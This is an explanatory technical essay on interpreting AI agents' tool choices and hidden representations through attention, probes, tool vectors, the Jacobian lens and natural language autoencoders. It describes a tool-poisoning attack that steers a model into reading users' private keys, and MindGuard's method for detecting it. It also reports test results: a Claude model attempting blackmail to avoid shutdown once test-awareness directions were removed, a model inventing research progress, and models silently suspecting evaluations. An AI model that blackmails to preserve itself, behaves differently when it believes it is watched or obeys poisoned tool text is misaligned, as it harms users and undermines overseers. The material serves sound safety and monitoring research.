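The size and plausibility of the edit also matter. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored 492 when it had already worked out 491, but it might have accepted the tool's answer to a harder problem. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies this by varying how plausible a corrupted result is and how the tool presents it. Its measure, the override rate, is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly without the tool but answers differently after receiving a corrupted result. This rate should be compared with how often the answer changes without corruption. It is also weak evidence about questions the agent can't answer alone, where it may depend on the tool much more.

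Restoring the state can itself introduce errors. If the copy lacks a file or setting that the live agent had, both sets of replays may differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend first checking that unchanged replays behave like live runs, within a margin chosen in advance. They add that token-for-token replay may be impossible with hosted models. In that case, the owner can still compare how often each outcome occurs, though this takes many more runs.

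## Explaining a tool choice from attention and hidden states

Suppose the coding assistant should have removed one file with delete_file but called delete_folder instead. The log shows that both tools were available, but not whether the model overlooked the definition of delete_file or took it into account and still chose delete_folder. A shorter tool list might help if the model overlooked the definition, but if it didn't, rearranging the prompt may achieve little.

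The owner of an open-weight model can look for the reason for a tool choice in the model's attention weights or activations. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, and their results don't fully agree.

### Attention to each tool definition

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, treats each tool definition in the prompt as one segment and measures its share of the attention weight, averaged over all heads and layers. The study's main quantity is the attention margin, which for *K* tools is

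$$\text{margin} = \bar{w}(\text{correct tool}) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq \text{correct}} \bar{w}(j)$$

If the correct tool has a share of 0.06 and three others have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the margin is 0.04. The subtraction cancels anything that raises every definition's share equally, but it doesn't correct for a definition's length.

Chen gave three models 300 requests each from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark for tool calls. Of the 900 choices, 198 were wrong. For these failures, the study compared the attention that each definition received from the last token of the prompt, before the call began:

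| Model | Failures | Correct tool had the most attention | Expected by chance | Correct tool had less than the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 71% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 86% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| All | 198 | 80% | 21% | 10% |

Chen concludes that the models usually attend to the right tool and go wrong later, at the readout, where the internal state becomes an output. The chance figures assume every definition is equally likely to come first. A fairer baseline would be how often the correct tool has the longest definition. That probably wouldn't reach 80%, but could well exceed 21%. All three models are small and date from 2024, so larger current models may fail for other reasons.

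### How the study counted failures

Chen's software produced the 198 failures by inserting each tool's name in turn as the start of the call, computing the average log-probability per token, and counting the highest-scoring name as the model's choice. This gave the correct tool 78.0% of the time. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the correct tool in 92.9% of cases, which leaves about 64 failures. Even if all 64 were among the 198, the models named the right tool in the other 134 when writing freely.

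At least two thirds of the failures therefore depend on the scoring method. Averaging per token can favour a long name whose later tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a two-token name has a total log-probability of −1.0 and a six-token name has −2.4. The model is about four times as likely to write the short name, but the long one has the higher average, −0.4 against −0.5. In such a case, the model attends to the right tool and would have called it. Someone would need to repeat the measurement on failures from free writing to find out whether models also attend most to the right tool when they actually call the wrong one.

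### Repairs that point to the right answer

Chen then tried to repair the 198 failures, and checked how often each change broke one of the 702 correct choices:

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0% |
| List the correct tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| List the correct tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of the correct name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
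| Raise attention to the correct definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Raise attention to the definition without the name | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
| Add a vector for the correct tool to the residual stream | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |

Chen infers from the gap between the prompt edits and most of the other changes that the problem lies in the readout. But moving a definition to the top of the list doesn't indicate that it is the right one, whereas the internal changes push the model directly towards the correct answer. A comparable prompt edit would tell the model which tool to call, and that would probably fix most failures too.

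The push on attention was also extremely strong. Chen added a constant *δ* to every attention score for the chosen definition, in all heads and layers. If the definition had a weight of *w*, its new weight is

$$w' = \frac{w e^{\delta}}{1 - w + w e^{\delta}}$$

With *δ* = 8, the value in the table, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.98, so the head copies almost nothing else. When the models wrote freely, this setting cut the share of correct names from 92.9% to 20%. Setting *δ* = 2, which raises 0.02 to only 0.13, fixed 67% of the failures in free writing and broke 4% of the correct choices. But the share of calls with both the right name and the right arguments fell from 63% to 59%.

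The boosted text includes the tool's name, so the extra attention may work partly by helping attention heads copy that name into the output. Boosting only the rest of the definition still repaired 43.9% of failures, so copying can't explain all the repairs. But this narrower boost also broke so many correct choices that the models did much worse than with no change.

Chen also argues that boosting attention and adding a vector act on the same bottleneck, because the two methods repaired largely the same failures. Of the failures repaired by at least one method, 86.5% were repaired by both. But each method repaired 180 of all 198 failures, and two unrelated methods with that success rate would overlap by about 83%, so the overlap is very weak evidence of a shared bottleneck.

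### Whether changing attention answers the old objection

Chen argues that Jain and Wallace's objection that attention is not explanation doesn't apply here, because the study manipulates attention instead of only observing it. The manipulation does control the choice. On artificial tasks with six tools each, four models chose correctly 19% of the time at *δ* = −12 and 97% of the time at *δ* = 12. Boosting attention to a wrong tool reduced the probability of choosing the right one to 2%. The pattern held in ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

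But Jain and Wallace changed attention weights too, to test whether a model's actual weights explain its output. Chen's largest pushes create weights the models would never have produced. At *δ* = −12 the definition gets almost no attention, and 19% is close to the 17% expected from guessing among six tools. It would be surprising if hiding a definition made no difference.

The main finding even supports the objection, because anyone who explained the 198 choices by pointing to the most attended tool would have named a tool that the scoring did not select in at least 80% of cases. A better test would stay within the normal range by using two similar requests, one that the assistant handled correctly and one that it didn't. The owner could copy the attention weights on the tool definitions from the successful run into the failed one. If the choice changed, the difference in attention was enough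 to affect it.

### Less attention, but still the most

Chen also found that the attention margin tends to be smaller in failures than in successes. This is compatible with the 80% figure, which compares tools within one request, while the margin compares one request with another. For example:

| Request | Correct tool | Highest other tool | Average of the other tools | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
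| Success | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Failure | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The correct tool gets the most attention in both rows, but its lead is much smaller in the failure. So a model can give a tool too little attention without overlooking it. The owner would learn more by comparing this lead with the correct tool's lead in similar requests that went well than by checking which tool got the most attention. For the same reason, comparing the 80% with the equivalent figure for successful calls would be more informative than comparing it with chance.

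The usual measure of how well such a signal separates successes from failures is the AUROC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a larger margin than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen measured the margin both before and after the model wrote its call:

| Tasks | Last token before the call | Tokens of the finished call |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.603 | 0.751 |
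| BFCL | 0.787 | 0.893 |

The higher figures in the last column are partly circular. Once a model has written a tool's name, attending to that tool's definition helps it fill in the arguments. Leaving out the name lowered the BFCL figure only to 0.877, but that measurement still included the argument tokens. The figures from before the call are better evidence of what led to the choice.

Both rows come from calls that the models wrote freely, so they represent ordinary failures better than the 198 do. In these failures, the right tool tended to receive relatively less attention, even before the call. This makes it more plausible than the study's title suggests that models partly overlook the right tool.

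### Letting attention choose the tool

Chen built a selector that works without access to the right answer. It takes the three tool names with the best scores and picks the one whose definition gets the most attention from the last prompt token. It overrides the model only when the model's top two names have similar scores. This raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% on BFCL and from 75.9% to 90.7% on Seal-Tools, another set of tool-calling tasks.

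However, 89.9% is below the 92.9% that the same models reached on BFCL by writing freely. When the test also counted arguments, the selector's calls were right 38.1% of the time, compared with 57.2% for free writing. This is because forcing the tool name disrupts the model's usual call format. When Chen instead gave the model the selector's choice as a hint, accuracy was 1.8 points higher than with free writing, a gain that could be due to chance.

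In airline customer-service tasks with several tool calls in a row, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points. The margin before the call predicted failures poorly in these tasks, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.73 in the two models that failed often enough to measure.

### Attention to a tool that the agent did not call

Attention may be more useful for finding out whether another tool's description influenced a call. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tool poisoning, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a tool's description. A description might tell the model to read the user's private login keys before it creates any folder. The model then reads the keys with an ordinary file tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so the log of calls doesn't show that it was involved.

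MindGuard looks for such influence as follows:

1. Combine the attention weights of all layers, counting the middle layers most.
2. Remove attention sinks. These are tokens among the 80 with the most attention whose attention is also spread very evenly over the tokens that attend to them.
3. For each tool description, square the weights it receives from the start of the call, up to the tool's name, and add them up. Do the same for the arguments.
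4. Divide each uncalled tool's total by the combined total for the user's request and the called tool. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

Squaring the weights reduces the effect of many tiny ones. One weight of 0.1 then counts ten times as much as ten weights of 0.01 combined, although the sums are equal before squaring.

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models, two of them both with and without a chain of thought. They report average precision, which is high when a method ranks attacks above harmless calls. It was 94% to 99% when the harmless calls came from prompts with no poisoned text, and 82% to 98% when they came from prompts with poisoned text that the model hadn't followed. The second comparison is more informative because the attacks and the harmless calls both came from prompts with poisoned text and differed only in whether the model followed it. When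 the method caught an attack, it identified the right source at least 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing the attention weights, so their results are correlational. MindGuard could also raise an alarm when no tool has been poisoned. In most of Chen's 198 failures, the most attended definition belonged to an unpoisoned tool that the scoring had not selected. The two studies calculate attention differently, so it's unclear how often MindGuard would raise an alarm over an ordinary mistake.

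### Reading the choice from activations

Activations might show which tool the model is preparing to call. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, took the residual stream at the last prompt token and averaged it over two or three requests for the same tool. They call the result a tool vector. To read a new request, they find the tool vector most similar to the model's current state *h*. To switch the choice from tool *a* to tool *b*, they add the difference between the two vectors:

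$$h' = h + \alpha\,(v_b - v_a)$$

They tested 210 pairs drawn from 15 made-up tools, on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The addition switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without it, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time, and random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs.

Reading the tool choice from the model's activations is weaker evidence than switching it. A separate sentence encoder, given only the text of the request, identified the right tool about as well as the activations did. The tool vectors may therefore reflect the topic of the request rather than the model's upcoming tool choice, which are hard to tell apart when the request is, for example, a question about the weather in Tokyo.

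Switching can also mislead, because at the last layer it could work just by raising the score of the tool's name. Wu and colleagues tested a vector designed to do only that, and at the last layer it worked at least as well as the tool vectors. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the tool vectors worked better, and removing the part that raises the names' scores left 92% to 100% of the switches in those layers. So part of the choice seems to form before the model selects the words.

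The method's limits matter a lot for the coding assistant. A change at the last layer affects only the first token of the tool's name, so it can't switch between names that share a first token, as delete_file and delete_folder probably do. The method also never switched between send_email and send_message, whose vectors were nearly parallel. With real APIs from the ToolBench dataset, it usually got the right subject area, such as finance, but got the exact tool in only about a third of pairs.

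Tool vectors can also help predict mistakes, because a model is more likely to call the wrong tool when a request is about equally close to two of them. This measure predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, though each model made only 13 to 61 errors. Comparing the probabilities of the full tool names worked about as well.

### Whether the model needs a tool

Other researchers have tested whether a model's activations show that it needs a tool at all. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that range from adding 20 and 20 to multiplying numbers in the trillions. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe on the activations at the last input token predicted these labels for new tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

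The signal was present even in models that couldn't act on it. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described a plan to call a tool but didn't produce a valid call. The probe's AUROC for that model was 0.93.

The probe may partly rely on signs of difficulty in the text, such as very long numbers. It still scored 0.83 or more within each of the three difficulty levels, so it does more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But each level mixes many kinds of task, so a comparison with a text-only program, like the one in Wu and colleagues' study, would be a useful check.

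Sun and colleagues also used the probe's reading to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, which said either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The result shows that the reading is useful, but it doesn't establish that the models had been using the same information themselves.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to find the source of the mismatch between when models need a tool and when they call one. They had four small models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. The models' decisions about whether to call a tool disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.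 In the two models they traced, most of the disagreement came from cases where a probe correctly identified whether a tool was needed but the model acted otherwise, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

"Knowing" may overstate what the probe found. The researchers trained it on the correct labels, which gave it an advantage over the model's own behaviour. A probe that learned to recognise long multiplications would do well on arithmetic even if the model never assessed its own ability.

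Cheng and colleagues also trained a probe for whether the model would make a call, and found that its direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for need in the late layers at the last token. This isn't surprising, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, and the two labels differ on a quarter to a half of the questions.

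Forcing the models to follow the need probe shows more clearly how good the probe is. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. But this model needed the calculator for only about 14.5% of the problems, so never calling it would have achieved most of that improvement. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, because that model needed the calculator for 40.6% of problems and following the probe reduced the mismatch from 37.8% to 14.8%.

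In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) applied the idea to multi-step agents. They split activations into features with sparse autoencoders and trained a probe on those features to predict whether the next step required a tool. The probe was right 75.3% of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. When gpt-oss-20b replayed 760 recorded tasks, it missed 34.2% of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these misses.

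On held-out steps for gpt-oss-20b, their probe recognised 74% of all steps that required a tool and wrongly flagged 23% of those that didn't. It therefore flagged the missed calls about as often as required calls in general. This suggests that the probe detects from the conversation that a tool is needed, and reveals little about what the model will do next. The strongest features fit that explanation, with labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language".

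When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten strongest features from the probe's input, its prediction changed on 4 of 10 steps. They didn't remove the features from the model itself, so the test shows which features the monitor depends on, not which ones the model uses. Probes on the raw activations predicted better on held-out steps, but the researchers prefer features because a person can inspect them after an alarm.

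### Which calls depend on which

Sun and Kazakov, who built the dependency graphs described in the previous section, also trained a probe to recover them from Qwen3-32B's activations. The probe takes the activations just after two calls and predicts whether the later call depends on the earlier one. Its AUROC was 0.869 on runs it hadn't seen.

Much of that comes from the order of the calls. The agent in the simulated shop usually finds the customer, looks up the order, and then changes it, and a classifier given only the positions of the calls scored 0.792. One that also compared the tools' names and the overlapping text scored 0.830. The activations add a modest amount to what a reader could get from the log. They add far more under the stricter rule for matching IDs, where position alone scored 0.658 and the activations improved on that by 0.289.

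To test whether the model uses this information, Sun and Kazakov patched activations from one run into the other in 80 pairs of runs that differed in one dependency. Patching layer 57 at the earlier call moved the probe's reading at the later call towards the other run's in 87.5% of pairs, but by less than 0.01 on average. The agent's next tool call never moved towards the other run's. They also found no change in Llama-3.3-70B's calls.

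So the information travels forward, but the experiment gives no evidence that it guides the choice of call. The experiment doesn't rule this out either, because the patch covered one layer at one position and had a tiny effect on the probe, and the original tool result was still in the input, where later tokens could attend to it again.

### Where attention and probes disagree

Chen compared the attention margin with a probe trained on last-layer activations to predict wrong choices. The table gives their AUROCs in the two models that failed often enough on the artificial tasks, and in two models on BFCL:

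| Tasks and model | Attention margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Artificial, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Neither the probe nor the margin is better everywhere. The artificial tasks draw on only 24 tools, which probably makes it easier for a probe to learn which situations go wrong. The margin also had an advantage, because it used the finished call while the probe used only the state before the call.

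The studies also disagree about where in the network a choice goes wrong. Chen found that boosting attention helped most in the deepest quarter of the layers and did harm in the first half. Chen cites Wu and colleagues as having established that failures occur at the readout, but in the current version of their paper they place part of the choice in the middle layers. They also warn that a change near the output can succeed merely by promoting the right name. Boosting attention to a definition that contains the name could work the same way, so success in the deepest layers doesn't show where the mistake began.

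Both signals failed as substitutes for an agent's own tool choices over several steps. When Wu and colleagues replaced each call with the tool whose vector was closest, success on 20 airline tasks changed by −30 to +5 points, depending on the model. The largest drop is similar to the 27 points that Chen's selector lost.

For the coding assistant, a disagreement between the signals could still be informative. Suppose delete_file had the largest share of attention before the call, with a margin typical of successful requests, but the activations were closer to the vector for delete_folder. The model probably took in the definition of delete_file, but something else in the input outweighed it. The owner could look for the cause by removing other segments, such as an earlier message about clearing the whole folder. Before that, the owner should check that the tool vectors can distinguish these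 two tools on requests where the right choice is obvious, since vectors for such similar tools may be almost parallel.

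## Reading what a model represents but does not show

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Suppose the coding assistant had concluded that the project was a fake set up to test it, and deleted the folder because doing so seemed to have no real consequences. If it never wrote this down, the tool log would show an ordinary call. An attribution map might give a high score to an odd file name, but it would not show what the model had inferred from that name.

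The outside signals do even worse when the hidden content doesn't affect the output, as with the chemist's memo about contaminated ethanol. An attribution map can't reveal such content, and a probe could find the contamination only because someone already suspected it was there.

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for turning activations into words without first guessing what the activations represent: natural language autoencoders in May and the simpler Jacobian lens in July.

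### The Jacobian lens

A model gets its logits by multiplying the final residual stream vector by a matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. It works fairly well near the end of the model but poorly in early layers, where a different direction may represent the same word.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by first translating the earlier vector into its late-layer form. They use a Jacobian, a table of gradients that gives how much each number in the final vector would change if each number in the earlier one changed slightly. For layer *ℓ*, they compute

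$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at token *t* in that layer and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read a vector *h*, they calculate

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\bigr)$$

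where norm is the model's usual rescaling. This ranks the whole vocabulary, and the researcher reads the top few words.

For example, a model might have two words and two numbers per vector. In the final layer, the first number is the score for "wall" and the second for "orange". An earlier layer has them in the opposite order, so $J_\ell$ swaps them. If the earlier vector is (2, 1), the logit lens uses it unchanged and ranks "wall" first. The Jacobian lens turns it into (1, 2) and, leaving out the rescaling, gives "orange" a probability of 0.73 and "wall" 0.27.

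The lens must average the gradient over many texts because the gradient in one text mixes a general tendency to say "orange" with whatever else the model is doing there. Averaging keeps the general tendency, so the lens picks out content that the model could put into words, even if it never does.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. In roughly the first third of its layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they only predict the next token. In the layers between, the readouts often name things that appear in neither the input nor the output.

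### Copying a sentence while thinking of citrus fruit

Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while writing "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at "ook", a token inside "crookedly". The top word was "orange" over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes came close. Other layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the last layers, the readout switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

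In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". These words are harder to dismiss as an echo of the prompt, because the prompt contained neither number.

When the model was given no instruction about the target concepts, they almost never appeared in the readout. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear more often, though much less often than telling the model to think about it. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. A word in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model is deliberately working on that subject.

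### Identical text, different readouts

In a second test, the researchers gave the model the same short passage after each of two questions. They first asked for the next word of the passage, which had to be an adjective, and then asked in a separate prompt for that word's part of speech. The model answered "unacceptable" to the first question and "adjective" to the second. Words such as "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage when the model had been asked the second question, and at none when it had been asked the first.

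The passage was identical in both cases, so the question must have caused the difference. The model also had to represent that an adjective was due each time, or it couldn't have supplied one. An empty readout therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information, or even that it isn't using it.

In one experiment, the model continued passages with fixed-width lines. It broke each line at about the right place, so it must have been tracking the number of characters. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens during this task, but they appeared when the researchers asked for the length of a line. In one passage, the model answered 46. Replacing the lens content for numbers in the forties with content for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

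Conversely, a word can appear in the lens even when the model's output doesn't rely on it. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

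### Swapping one concept for another

Each word has its own direction in each layer, called its lens vector. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby", and *V* is the matrix with these two as its columns, the swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amount of each vector in *h*, and *σ* swaps the two amounts. If *h* has 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", it ends up with 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and the rest of it stays the same.

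Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for an item that hadn't been among its ten most likely answers. To test whether lens vectors are special or any representation of a concept would work, they also made a separate vector for each concept. They took the model's activations after "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each of these vectors with a positive sum of 16 lens vectors, and repeated the experiment with that sum and with the remainder.

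| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of each concept made of lens vectors | 59% |
| The rest of each concept | 5% |

The middle row is striking because that part accounts for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept's vector. The 5% for the rest fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens content at its normal values, so even that small effect apparently passed through lens vectors in later layers.

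Two features of the experiment's design make the gap look larger than it is in ordinary use. First, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the rest, so rescaling enlarged it about fourfold relative to the rest. Second, lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, so they would be expected to have an advantage in an experiment about which word the model says.

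Experiments on unspoken steps in reasoning avoid the second problem. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent "spider" without outputting the word. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken step produced the answer that matched the new step 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the "ant" vector probably didn't change the answer just by containing some "6".

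### Readouts in an investigation

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing program invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and described research progress it had invented. The log alone doesn't rule out that the model misread the results or lost track of them. But the lens, applied at a position inside the false results, gave "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests the model had taken them for a prompt injection attack.

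The researchers also ran a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens gave "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and it wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

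Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a more mundane explanation for part of this in one of the three reviews that Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Removing the direction for "test" may simply stop the model from writing the word, and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may behave differently. Nanda still expects a real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs, including those where it didn't mention a test.

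### What the lens can miss

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. The readout is also a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be present without showing how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise.

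Behaviour that has become automatic is a more serious gap for oversight. The model placed its line breaks without any trace in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could work the same way if training had reinforced it enough. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient.

How much the lens misses depends partly on what it measures. The paper compares what the lens reads to the contents of a global workspace, an idea from theories of consciousness. According to this idea, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can use. If a language model has such a space and the lens reads it well, the readout should cover most of what the model can reason with flexibly.

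Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find the parallel convincing in several respects. The content is reportable, limited in amount and available to many later computations. They also list differences:

- People can hold three or four items in mind, while about 25 lens vectors are active at once. Many of these overlap in meaning, though, and later tests with lists of unrelated words suggest a limit of about six.
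- In the brain, content enters the workspace suddenly or not at all. The paper doesn't fully establish this for the model, although experiments that Anthropic added after their first draft point that way.
- Brain activity can sustain itself in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations are unusually accessible but aren't yet convinced that they form one system. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, with little connection between them. The lens would find both kinds, since it selects any representation that promotes a future word. They also expect any real workspace to match the lens only roughly. For example, the workspace might have a single representation for dogs, even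 though the vocabulary includes "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", and a separate one for sheepdogs, which have no single token.

Both groups also discuss whether these findings are evidence of consciousness. The paper takes no position on this, and the lens's usefulness for monitoring does not depend on the answer.

Nanda's group ran the most direct check by building a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 short texts. Nanda regards the core claims as replicated, but the results were mixed. Tests with translations and typing errors worked, while tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model is weaker. On two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unstated intermediate step. The swaps in Qwen may therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that "France" and "Paris" have similar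 vectors, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the Qwen lens also showed these tokens at the ends of ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry. An English vocabulary would probably hide this. When Nanda's group pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that what a lens can show depends heavily on which concepts have their own token.

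Nanda recommends the lens to investigators as a source of hypotheses. It can suggest that the model interpreted a search result as an attack, which might not occur to someone reading the log, but investigators need other evidence to confirm this.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of a list of words, so it can express how concepts relate. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, estimates the activation from the description.

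Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimise the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim AV(h)$$

where *h* is the activation, *z* the description that the verbaliser (*AV*) writes, and *AR* the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of an activation, and training favours those that allow a better reconstruction.

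The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If the average squared distance between the activations and $\bar{h}$ is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions from text missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

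The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first taught the verbaliser to summarise the text an activation came from, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language helped keep the descriptions readable afterwards.

#### False details and repeated themes

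For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. This can happen because the training loss rewards naming the king if doing so moves the reconstruction towards the right dynasty, whether or not the passage mentions him.

An example from Claude Opus 4.6 shows how researchers use a description of a model's activation even when some of its details are wrong. The model was completing a rhyme whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. But nearly every paragraph of the description mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit".

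Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually still fit the general theme, and that claims which recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. This makes sense if the activation fixes the theme but not the details. The verbaliser would then fill in the details afresh each time, so they would vary while the theme stayed the same. Repetition isn't proof, though, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake.

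### Checking descriptions without a correct answer

No one can look up what a model privately represents, so the researchers used several indirect checks.

One test was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In the description of the rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the end of the line. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. The result shows that the description had captured something that can control the rhyme, though a large change to the activation can create an effect that wasn't part of the original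 computation.

Researchers also looked for the cause that a description implied. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An attribution graph similarly helped them look for the cause when the model reported 491 after its tool had returned 492.

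A third check concerned whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers couldn't verify any single reading, but they could predict how readings should vary. The descriptions indicated suspicion more often for test transcripts than for conversations with real users, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions indicated suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's own mentions of it stayed near zero in most.

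The third check has a weakness because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model. If an activation encodes the details of an artificial-looking scenario, the verbaliser might infer that the scenario is a test even if the original model did not. Its readings would still rise for tests and fall for realistic inputs. Comparing the descriptions with the Jacobian lens, which can't draw inferences, helps a little. Nanda thinks agreement between the two is some support for both, but notes that they probably depend on the same structure in the model's word vectors.

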